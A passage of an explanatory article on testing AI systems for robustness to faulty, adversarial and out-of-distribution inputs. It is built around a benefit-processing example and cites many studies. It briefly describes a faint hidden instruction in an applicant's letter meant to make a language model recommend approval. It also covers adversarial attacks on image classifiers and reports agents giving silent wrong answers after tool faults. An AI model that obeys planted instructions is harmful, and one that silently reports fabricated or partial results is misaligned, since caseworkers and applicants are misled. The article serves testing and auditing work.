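# Robustness testing of AI systems: erroneous, adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

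## What does it mean to test an AI system for robustness?

Robustness testing measures how an AI system behaves when its inputs or working conditions depart from the ordinary. Developers usually judge a machine-learning model on test data from the same source as its training data. The results, called clean performance, can be a poor guide to how the system will do in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that graded eye photographs for diabetic damage as well as certified ophthalmologists during its development, but could not grade many of the photographs taken in clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor. The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be robust.

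Suppose a public authority uses an AI system to handle benefit applications. Applicants send in a paper form with payslips and letters. The authority scans the pages, and a language model extracts facts such as income and household size and recommends whether a caseworker should grant or refuse the benefit. On ordinary applications, the recommendation is correct 95% of the time. Suppose the authority then receives three unusual applications.

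In one envelope, coffee has run across a payslip, and an income of 1,300 euros looks like 1,800 in the smudged scan. This is an erroneous input, meaning one that is damaged or wrong without anyone intending harm. Other examples are typing errors, empty fields, blurred images and failed calls to other software. Another envelope holds a landlord's letter with an instruction to the model to recommend approval, printed so faintly that a person would hardly see it. This is an adversarial input, which someone has chosen or altered to make the system fail. The remaining application is undamaged and nobody has tampered with it, but the applicant used a new version of the form, which the authority introduced after the developers had trained the model. The box for monthly income is now for yearly income. This is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which comes from a different population or situation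 than the training data.

### Robustness of what, to what, within what tolerance

Official definitions of robustness tend not to specify the circumstances in which a system must perform well. The US standards agency NIST uses one that refers to a system maintaining its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on neural networks adopted by the European standards bodies uses the phrase "any circumstances". No useful system could meet that definition because, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, every model performs worse under some set of conditions. Testers therefore can't use a definition that doesn't list the conditions. An older software engineering definition, from 2010, is a little more specific. It appears in *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, a systems-engineering reference work,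 and requires correct function despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A draft standard from the international bodies ISO/IEC defines the related term "stability" in terms of "specified perturbations on input", which makes a test possible because the perturbations must be specified.

Tamponi and colleagues split the question of robustness into two parts, which aspect of performance has to hold steady ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). They compare two similar medical systems, both neural networks that detect disease in images. One detects kidney cancer, and researchers tested it against six methods of attack. The other detects tuberculosis, and researchers trained it on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both studies used the same performance measure, but they tested robustness to different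 changes, so we could infer almost nothing about one system from a good result for the other.

Freiesleben and Grote add two more parts and give the whole a formula. A robustness target $T$ (say, the share of correct recommendations) is robust to a modifier $M$ (say, the sharpness of the scan) over a domain $D_M$ (the range of blur under consideration) with tolerance $\alpha_T$ if

$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M .$$

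Here $d_T$ measures how far the target has moved, and $do(M)=m$ means that the tester sets the modifier to $m$ rather than waiting for that value to occur. The words "for all" make the definition strict. If performance collapses at even one level of blur inside the domain, the system is not robust, however rarely that level occurs in practice. Informally, robustness is the ability of a system to keep stated behaviour within a stated tolerance under stated changes of input or conditions.

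Each of these choices can change the conclusion. Suppose the benefit system wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly approves 40 of 1,000 clean applications, but wrongly refuses 30 and wrongly approves 20 when the scans are blurred. It makes the correct recommendation 95 per cent of the time in both cases, so that measure shows no harm from blur, even though the number of people wrongly refused has tripled. Which errors to count depends on the harm they do. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a child-safety video filter, which should hide some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one, with a shoplifting detector whose owner may tolerate false alarms.

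A measure of how well a system tolerates disturbance should be read alongside its performance without disturbance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, by dividing their accuracy under disturbance by their accuracy without it, and caps the score at 1. An agent that falls from 90 to 81 per cent and one that falls from 50 to 45 per cent both score 0.9. The ratio is meant to isolate the decline, so it doesn't show how accurate the agent was to begin with. A program that refused every application would score 1 even if most of its decisions were wrong, because disturbing the inputs would not change its output.

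Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that only trivial behaviour can meet one natural robustness requirement. For example, a model that recognises handwritten digits might be required, whenever it labels a realistic image "2", to give the same label to every realistic image within some fixed small distance. If a picture of a 2 can be turned into a picture of a 3 through a chain of realistic images, each within that distance of the one before, the label can't change at any step, so the 3 must also be labelled "2". If such chains connect all realistic images, the model must label either all of them "2" or none. Hornischer also considers letting the safe distance vary from input to input, but finds this too weak and thinks a probabilistic notion is more promising. Testers should normally set a pass mark that allows some rate of failure, because every useful system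 has borderline cases where a small change in the input ought to change the answer.

With these parts in hand one can turn a vague assurance into a robustness claim: a testable statement that names the system, the behaviour it must keep, the change it must withstand and the pass mark. "Our system copes well with poor scans" is not one. The following is, with invented figures:

> Testers blur the scans of 2,000 archived applications at each of three stated strengths. At each strength, version 3 of the benefit system, including its scanning software, recommends the correct outcome for at least 93 per cent of the applications and wrongly refuses at most 1.5 per cent.

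The pass mark is the acceptance criterion, and the testers have to set it before they see any results. The claim does not cover coffee stains, hidden instructions or new forms, each of which needs its own claim.

### Three different quantities

The three kinds of input also require different calculations. Let $f$ be the system, $x$ an input, $y$ the correct answer and $D$ the population of ordinary cases. A loss $L(f(x),y)$ measures how bad the system's answer is. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the expected loss is the error rate.

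For erroneous inputs, let $C$ be a distribution of faults, so that a fault $c$ turns the clean input $x$ into $c(x)$. The quantity of interest is an average over both cases and faults:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[L(f(c(x)),y)\big].$$

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) states the same idea in terms of accuracy, where $C$ approximates how often each fault occurs in the world.

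For adversarial inputs there is no such frequency, because the attacker picks. Let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs that the attacker can make out of $x$ without changing the correct answer. Its size depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and can afford. Then

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

The formula above averages worst-case losses, so the common label "worst case" is only partly right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the expectation is still over clean examples and only the loss is a worst case, taken near each example. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the attacker's choice outside the average, which taken literally means that the attacker must use the same alteration on every image. In the formula above, the attacker chooses a separate alteration for each input and so can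 do more damage. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a formula that also allows a separate choice for each input as standard.

For OOD inputs nothing happens to the individual input. The population itself changes, from $D$ to some other population $Q$:

$$R_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

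$R_{\text{fault}}$ and $R_{\text{attack}}$ can differ widely. Suppose ten kinds of smudge occur equally often, and for each application exactly one of them leads to a wrong recommendation. Then $R_{\text{fault}}$ is 10 per cent. An attacker who can choose the smudge and knows which one works succeeds every time, so $R_{\text{attack}}$ is 100 per cent. If the attacker can produce every fault that occurs naturally, $R_{\text{attack}}$ is never smaller than $R_{\text{fault}}$.

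No such inequality relates $R_{\text{shift}}$ to the other two. A system whose recommendations no smudge can change may get every recommendation wrong on the new form, or it may do as well as before. The correct answers can change too. If the authority raises the income limit, a payslip that used to justify a refusal can now justify a grant, even though every pixel is the same. Standard training minimises average loss on the source population, and *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that this gives no protection when the target population differs.

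Improving one kind of robustness does not reliably improve another. Earlier research had found that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples altered to fool it, can make the model worse at handling shifted data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) confirms that trade-off but also identifies conditions under which adversarial perturbations help with shift. Developers therefore have to measure whether the effect is helpful or harmful.

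To estimate $R_{\text{fault}}$, a tester samples faults at roughly their natural frequency, and to estimate $R_{\text{shift}}$, the tester collects labelled cases from the new population. Estimating $R_{\text{attack}}$ requires a search for the most damaging input, which the tester may not find. Gilmer and colleagues warn that an imperfect search makes a system look more robust than it is.

### Hard cases

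It can be hard to tell from an input alone whether it is erroneous or adversarial. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an attack in which black and white stickers on a real stop sign made an image classifier give the attackers' chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. If a child with no thought of cars happened to put the same stickers in the same places, the camera would record the same picture. Gilmer and colleagues follow a definition on which an example is adversarial because "an adversary supplied it", not because of any special property of the example. On that view the attackers' sign is an adversarial input and the child's is an erroneous one, although the classifier gives the same wrong answer to both.

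Accidental and deliberate changes to an input call for different tests, even when the resulting pictures are identical. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) overlaid images of maple, oak and poplar leaves on pictures of five road signs. They chose leaves because people would assume that a leaf on a sign had landed there naturally. A small research classifier misread 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf. But for each combination, the researchers had tried a grid of positions, several sizes and eight rotations, and kept the placement that produced the most confident mistake. Ten out of 15 is therefore an estimate in the spirit of $R_{\text{attack}}$. To estimate how often naturally fallen leaves would cause the same classifier to fail, one would have to place leaves at random and count the errors, and the rate could be far lower.

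The same typing error can be an erroneous or an adversarial input, depending on why it was made. A benefit applicant who misspells an employer's name by accident has produced an erroneous input. If another applicant has discovered by trial that the same misspelling stops the system from matching a second job to its records, and uses it deliberately, the input is adversarial. A tester would draw accidental errors from a record of how people mistype, and would find deliberate ones by searching for misspellings that prevent a match.

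An input can be both erroneous and out of distribution (OOD), and whether it is OOD depends on the training data. Fog is one of the fifteen types of image damage in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, and they advise researchers not to train their networks on any of the fifteen. If a network's makers follow that advice and its other training pictures show no fog, a foggy picture is both erroneous and OOD. Once the training data includes plenty of foggy pictures, the same picture is still a degraded image but is no longer OOD.

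The classes differ by how an input arises, and one input can belong to two of them. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) separates adversarial from non-adversarial changes by intent and notes that either can produce a distribution shift. Hornischer likewise counts attacks as synthetic shifts. So nobody can classify a test case just by looking at it, and a test plan has to describe the process that generates the inputs. Testers may well use the coffee stain twice, placing it once at random and once where it does the most harm.

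### Models and systems, tests and audits

Anyone who claims robustness also has to define the boundaries of what was tested. The model is the trained component. The system includes everything around it, which in the benefit example means the scanner, the software that checks for missing fields, the rules that route a case, and arguably the caseworker. The model can fail without the system failing. The system can also fail because the scanner dropped a page, even if the model worked correctly.

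Attacks that work against an image-recognition model can be much less effective against a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks that hide road signs from such models on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when the attackers lacked access to the target's internals. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent, though attacks on one function of one system succeeded every time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. A car with this feature retains a detected sign until it has passed it, so an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there were ten such moments, for example, and they were independent,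 an attack that worked 90 per cent of the time at each would succeed overall with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that does not exist, because a single false detection is enough. If the attacker has a 10 per cent chance at each of ten moments, the attack succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, about 65 per cent. The surrounding system may therefore amplify a model's failures instead of softening them, and only testing the whole system can show which it does.

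*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a study of what such audits should cover, distinguishes tests from audits by their purpose. A test produces observations of how a system behaved under particular conditions, while an audit judges whether the available evidence, including test results, adequately supports a stated claim. Suppose the benefit system passes its test, with 94 per cent correct recommendations and 1.2 per cent wrongful refusals at the strongest blur, and better results at the milder strengths. An auditor would still want to know whether the authority's scanners ever produce worse blur than that, whether version 3 is the version in use, and whether the 2,000 applications all came from one office.

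The auditor's access determines how many of these questions they can settle. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access, which exposes the model's internal parameters and computations. They add "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documentation and the developers' own evaluations. An auditor with only black-box access could repeat the blur test and get the same 94 per cent, but would have little chance of discovering that the developers had trained the model on the test scans.

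## How are systems tested on erroneous inputs, and how often do they fail?

Testers deliberately damage ordinary inputs and compare the system's performance on them with its performance on clean inputs, a method called fault injection. The blur test of the benefit system is a small example. A fuller test would also cover pages dropped by the scanner, boxes applicants leave empty and, if the system looks up wages in a payroll register, times when the register is offline.

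Testers begin by listing the input faults that the system will meet in use. The authority can find many of these in its own files, such as the letters caseworkers write when they cannot read an application. Published catalogues can add faults that nobody in the office has thought of. *perturber* (2026) describes a program that alters text for robustness tests in 68 ways, grouped into 11 families.

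For each fault on the list, testers write a fault model, a rule that turns a clean input into a faulty one. A rule for typing errors might replace 2 per cent of characters with a neighbour on the keyboard. If the rule also applies to digits, it can turn an income of 1,300 into 1,400, and the correct recommendation may change. Testers therefore have to check that a careful reader could still find the right answer in the damaged input. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on altered benchmark questions, used a language model and three experts to look for lost information. In 99.8 per cent of the judged cases, the altered question still contained everything crucial. Research teams tend to write their own rules, and according to *perturber*, small differences between these rules make it hard to compare results across studies.

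The testers then choose several severities for each fault, such as typos in 2, 5 and 10 per cent of words, because a single severity would not show whether performance declines slowly or collapses at some point. For an agent, severity can be the share of tool calls that fail. In an experiment in *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), randomly rejecting 10 per cent of calls noticeably lowered performance, and rejecting 30 per cent lowered it further. Higher severity does not always lower performance more. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tested six language models on altered French text, one model lost less accuracy at the high setting for typos than at the low one.

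Finally, the testers run the same cases with and without the injected faults, so that nothing else differs. Where they inject the faults determines which parts of the system they test. If they blur an image before the scanning software reads it, they test both that software and the language model, but if they misspell words in the extracted text, they test only the steps after extraction.

### Images: ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

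The best-known graded fault test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies fifteen kinds of damage, including blur, snow and heavy file compression, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Each kind is applied at five levels of severity, so the benchmark contains 75 damaged versions of the test set.

Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

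$$CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the fifteen corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

Suppose the authority wants to replace its old scanning software and uses the old program as the baseline instead of AlexNet. The testers use only two faults at three severities to keep the arithmetic short. The entries are made-up percentages of fields that each program misreads.

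| | Clean | Blur, severity 1 / 2 / 3 | Faint print, severity 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 10 | 12 / 18 / 30 | 15 / 30 / 45 |
| New program | 2 | 5 / 11 / 20 | 10 / 24 / 38 |

For blur, the new program's errors add up to 36 and the old one's to 60, so the corruption error is 60 per cent. For faint print, the sums are 72 and 90, which gives 80 per cent. The mCE is the average of the two, 70 per cent.

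The new program makes fewer mistakes in every column, but its clean error was also much lower to begin with. To measure the decline alone, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error at each severity before they divide. For blur this gives $(36-6)/(60-30)$, or 100 per cent, and for faint print $(72-6)/(90-30)$, or 110 per cent. The relative mCE is 105, so damage adds slightly more errors to the new program than to the old one. Among real networks, ResNet-50, a later design, had a clean error of 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5 and an mCE of 76.7, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found no real progress from AlexNet to the ResNets on the relative measure.

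The mCE gives every fault the same weight, but some faults are more common than others in the authority's post. Suppose 80 per cent of its pages are clean, 15 per cent have the mildest blur and 5 per cent have the faintest print. The new program then misreads $0.80\times2+0.15\times5+0.05\times38=4.25$ per cent of fields, and the 5 per cent of pages with the faintest print cause 45 per cent of the errors. Unlike an mCE, this weighted figure is an estimate of $R_{\text{fault}}$.

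Recent image models perform well on mildly damaged images but much worse on severely damaged ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists ImageNet-C results by severity, with higher figures meaning worse performance. From the mildest severity to the strongest, the figure rises from 6.4 to 39.3 for a large model trained on about five billion captioned pictures, and from 30.3 to 81.7 for a model trained on ImageNet alone. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the models it compares. Large web datasets probably include many blurred and foggy pictures, so part of the improvement may come from training on the same kinds of damage.

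### When nobody knows the right answer

Calculating the mean corruption error (mCE) requires labelled cases. An authority with 50,000 archived applications may know the correct outcome for only a few hundred of them, because an experienced caseworker needs an hour to check one. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for labels by comparing the system's outputs with one another. Testers specify how the output should respond to a change in the input, then count the violations.

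The order of the pages in an application, for example, should not affect the recommendation. Suppose the testers shuffle the pages of 1,000 unlabelled applications and 23 recommendations switch between grant and refusal. One of the two recommendations must be wrong in each of those 23 cases, so the testers have found 23 errors without knowing any of the correct outcomes. The test does not detect cases in which the system was wrong both times.

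Hendrycks and Dietterich use the same idea for pictures. Their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a photograph tilts, shifts or brightens a little from frame to frame. The flip probability is the share of steps between frames at which the model's label changes, regardless of whether the label is correct. If the label changes three times in a sequence of 31 frames, which has 30 steps, the flip probability is 10 per cent.

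CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, combines such tests with ordinary ones. Testers draw up a grid with one row for each ability the system needs and three columns. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output alone, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Part of a grid for the benefit system could look like this:

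| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the household | "I live with my two children" means three people | Change the children's names | Add a third child: the count must rise by one |
| Using the income | A payslip for 1,300 euros gives an income of 1,300 | Write 1300.00 instead of 1,300 | Lower the income to 1,100: a grant must not become a refusal |

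The column of known answers is still necessary, because a program that refuses every application also passes the page-shuffling test.

### Missing, swapped and impossible values

The benefit system puts the facts it extracts into a table, where values can be missing, in the wrong column or impossible. With some of these faults, the original recommendation is no longer correct. If the income is missing, for example, the file supports neither a grant nor a refusal, so the system should request the payslip. The testers therefore have to write down the expected behaviour for each fault before they inject it. Otherwise they would score a sensible request for information as a failure and a lucky guess as correct.

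*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that the accuracy of some models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, declines when patient data are incomplete. A doctor missing the same data would presumably also do worse, so the decline alone does not show a fault in the model. Counting how often the model's responses requested the missing data would be more informative.

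Simple rules catch many impossible values. If an income of 1,300 euros is swapped with a household size of 2, the system receives a household of 1,300 people, which a range check will reject. If the income is swapped with a rent of 900 euros, both values look normal, and only a comparison with the payslip reveals the swap.

An agent that never looks at the evidence against a false input needs a different fix from one that reads the evidence and ignores it, but a failure rate alone doesn't distinguish them. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) altered records that AI agents read while serving customers of a simulated shop and airline. In one altered record, the return flight left before the outbound one, so the record contradicted itself. Another listed a different version of the product from the one the customer had ordered, which the agent could discover only by matching the order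 to the product catalogue. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a false value and also received evidence against it at some point. In 27 of those runs, the evidence arrived only after the agent had first used the information.

### Typos, formatting and phrasing

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied whether the way patients write affects the medical advice language models give them. They took questions linked to cancer patients' records and health questions from Reddit, left out conditions specific to one sex, and made nine altered versions of each message. Simple programs inserted typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the text in capitals or lower case. A language model rewrote messages in a more hesitant or more colourful style, and swapped or removed signs of gender. Four models, including GPT-4, answered every version three times. One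 of them, Llama 3 8B, also recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or similar resource.

A language model can change its advice even when it gets the same message twice. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore measured how often the advice changed between runs on the unaltered message, and report only the increase above that rate. Advice on managing at home changed more often, by 7.0 percentage points after typos, 6.4 after extra spaces and 12.9 after colourful rewriting. Overall accuracy did not change, but the advice erred more often towards too little care. Wrongful switches to managing at home rose by 1.8 points with typos, 3.1 with extra spaces and 4.6 with text in lower case.

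*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how models and clinicians respond when the patient's gender or the style of language changes but the clinical content stays the same. The models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did. The comparison with clinicians matters because a dramatic message could itself be medical evidence that a doctor would respond to as well.

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models than the patient-message study, which used GPT-4 and other models that are now old. They included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and used six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful word-level change on each benchmark lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. These figures overstate the effect of ordinary sloppy typing because they count only the worst change.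 Three of the most damaging changes (typos, extra spaces and the deletion of common words) lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.8 points on average, and by 2.4 when it reasoned step by step before answering. The worst kind of stray characters around the question lowered the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 21.6 points.

Real letters often contain several flaws at once, and their effects can compound. When Romanou and colleagues tested one small model with pairs of changes, some pairs lowered its performance by up to about 45 per cent, far more than either change alone. The order of the changes also affected the result.

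High accuracy on clean text does not show that a model is robust to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models sort users' requests by purpose. The model with the best accuracy on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as the related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lowercasing the text had no measurable effect on this task but did affect medical advice, so results for one task are a poor substitute for a test on another.

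Input faults can also make a model's confidence estimates less reliable. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, heavy typos lowered the six models' accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but the quality of their probabilities did not reliably decline less. If the benefit system passes a case to a caseworker whenever the model's confidence is below 90 per cent, testers need to check that this threshold still catches the errors when the letters are full of typos.

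### Agents and faulty tools

When the benefit system looks up an applicant's wages, the payroll register may return an error message, or it may return last year's wages without flagging them as outdated. After either fault, the system may still reach the correct recommendation, perhaps by using the payslip. It may fail visibly by reporting that it could not obtain the data. Or it may give a silent wrong answer, meaning a wrong recommendation with no sign of trouble.

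In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) counted these outcomes for four AI agents. The agents carried out 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, while the researchers introduced one of nine faults at a chosen tool call. The table gives percentages for all 2,100 runs with an assigned fault, and separately for three of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct anyway | Visible failure | Silent wrong answer |
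|---|---|---|---|
| All nine faults | 45.6 | 37.1 | 17.3 |
| Incomplete data returned | 39.5 | 22.2 | 38.3 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 78.1 | 15.3 |

When tools refused access, the agents gave few correct answers but usually admitted the failure. Incomplete data was more dangerous. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the true figure was 48,750. To check that the content of the tool's reply was responsible for the difference, Kaynar and colleagues interfered at the same point and changed only what the tool returned. The agents gave wrong answers without flagging a problem in 35.2 per cent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0 per cent when it explicitly refused.

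Silent wrong answers matter most because nobody has a reason to look for them. A caseworker can take over after a visible failure, and the applicant loses some time, but after a silent one an eligible family may be refused and never appeal, with nothing in the error log to alert the authority. This difference is not visible from the share of correct answers alone. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6 per cent of the faulted runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9 per cent, but DeepSeek-V4 gave silent wrong answers in 5.5 per cent of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0 per cent. Testers should still report correct answers and visible failures alongside silent errors, since a system could avoid silent errors entirely by passing every case to a caseworker.

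Kaynar and colleagues do not report how often the agents succeeded without faults, so their figures do not show how much the faults reduced success. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a test to measure this in *RITE*. They gave ten models the same task with the same history of earlier steps and varied one piece of evidence, which was correct, plausible but wrong, or replaced by an obvious failure. The models completed 72 to 83 per cent of tasks when the evidence was correct, 51 to 56 per cent after an obvious failure, and 28 to 40 per cent when the evidence was plausible but wrong. They noticed that the plausible evidence was wrong, and did something about it, in 21 to 34 per cent of runs.

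Models often failed the task even when they detected the wrong value. In those runs, they succeeded 66 per cent of the time if they called the original tool again and 39 per cent of the time if they did not.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents noticed problems more often than in Zhang and colleagues' study, but still noticed plausible wrong values less often than error messages. Across six models, agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an error message and 58.8 per cent of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 per cent of runs in which the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Kraishan counted any message that treated the result as a problem, whereas Zhang and colleagues also required a remedial action, which may partly explain why their figures are much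 lower than 58.8 per cent.

The two studies seem to disagree about the harm because they measured different outcomes. Kraishan compared the state of the files, bookings and orders at the end of each run. Agents given a wrong value ended in the same state as a clean run 60.4 per cent of the time, while two clean runs matched each other 63.3 per cent of the time. But if an agent reads a wrong figure and only repeats it to the user, that state does not change. Zhang and colleagues graded the final answer, and wrote their questions so that the answer depended on the altered value. Their measure is the better guide for the benefit system, whose main product is a recommendation.

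Tests on other tasks found similar results. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports that recovery rates were 37.15 per cent lower after silent faults than after explicit errors. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with faults such as timeouts and week-old values. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used incorrect data.

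Instructions to be careful have had limited success. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Silent wrong answers fell from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall, but did not fall when the data were incomplete, because an agent that treats half a table as the whole is using real values, not inventing them. A second model, combined with code that compared the answer with the tools' outputs, reduced the overall rate to 10.8 per cent. With incomplete data the rate was still 32.1 per cent, because a total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

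### Do synthetic faults resemble real ones?

A fair objection is that a program generates all these faults, and its rules do not describe the faults caused by coffee, worn scanners and tired applicants. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur did not make it robust to other types, so a computed blur may also be a poor substitute for the authority's scanner in a test. Typing errors raise the same doubt, because a program scatters them at random while people tend to misspell particular words. Gourabathina and colleagues plan to add alterations made by people.

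Artificial faults can be too mild. In RITE, an agent could get the correct value by repeating the original call, but a payroll register with outdated wages would return the same wrong figure every time. Some injected faults also have no effect. In Kaynar's experiment, this was true of 84 of the 307 faults meant to make data incomplete, for example because the tool had returned only a single row. The 38.3 per cent in the table includes those runs, so it probably understates the risk when an agent does receive incomplete data. Kraishan instead excluded the 226 of 1,920 runs in which the fault never occurred. Either method is defensible, but readers need to know which one was used to calculate a given rate.

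Testers can make their faults more realistic by taking more of the test from real operations. Zhang and colleagues used workflows already in use and inputs from production logs, but constructed the wrong values themselves. Kaynar and colleagues had a real operating system deny access to files, so the agents saw genuine error messages.

The benefit authority has an even better source. When a caseworker asks an applicant to resend an unreadable page, the authority gets a damaged and a clean copy of the same document, so it knows the correct reading. Suppose the system misreads 12 per cent of fields on 300 such damaged pages, but only 5 per cent on pages that the testers blurred to a degree they considered typical. Their fault model is then too mild for damage of this kind, and they should revise it. The real pairs are also biased, because they include only pages that somebody recognised as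 unreadable. To cover pages that the system misreads without anyone noticing, the testers still need to inject faults themselves.

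## How are classifiers tested against an attacker, and what can be proved about them?

To test a system against an attacker, testers take the attacker's role and search for the most damaging input. Researchers have developed this search most fully for image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes, because small changes to a picture are easy to measure. Attacks on language models change words and need other kinds of search.

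### What the attacker knows, may change, can afford and wants

Before the search starts, testers write down the threat model, including the attacker's goal. The table compares an applicant who uploads a PDF to the benefit system with the attacker in a widely used research test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| | Benefit applicant | CIFAR-10 test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The decisions on their own past applications | The whole network, including its weights |
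| Permitted change | Any pixel of their own documents, if a caseworker would still read the same facts | Every colour value, by at most 8 of its 255 steps |
| Budget | A few applications a year | As many computations as the attack program runs |
| Goal | A grant instead of a refusal | Any wrong label |

Testers often assume that the attacker has white-box access to the network, though few attackers do in practice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the attacker the network and full details of its defence, and withhold only the random numbers that the defence will draw while it runs. A black-box attacker has strictly fewer options, so a system that withstands every white-box attack would also withstand every black-box attack, and its security wouldn't depend on keeping the weights secret.

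The attacker's goal also affects the success rate. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular label. ImageNet has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. Athalye and colleagues considered such a success uninformative, so they drew a random target class for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In the benefit system, an attack that turns the applicant's own grant into a refusal should not count as a success.

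A test can refute a robustness claim only if it stays within the claim's threat model. If a developer claims that a classifier withstands changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, an error on a picture with changes of 40 steps doesn't refute the claim, even if nobody would notice the difference.

### Searching a small ball

In the most common attack on image classifiers, the attacker may add any pattern $\delta$ to a picture $x$, so long as the pattern is small. Researchers measure its size with a norm, a formula that turns a list of changes into one number. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one large change can count as much as many small ones. The patterns with a norm of at most $\varepsilon$ form a "ball" around the picture, and the attacker looks for the one with the highest loss:

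$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y).$$

This is the maximum inside $R_{\text{attack}}$, with the ball as the set $A(x)$ of inputs the attacker can make.

Nobody can try every pattern, so attackers follow the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the program changes every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has then left the ball, the program moves it back to the edge. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, one update is

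$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big),$$

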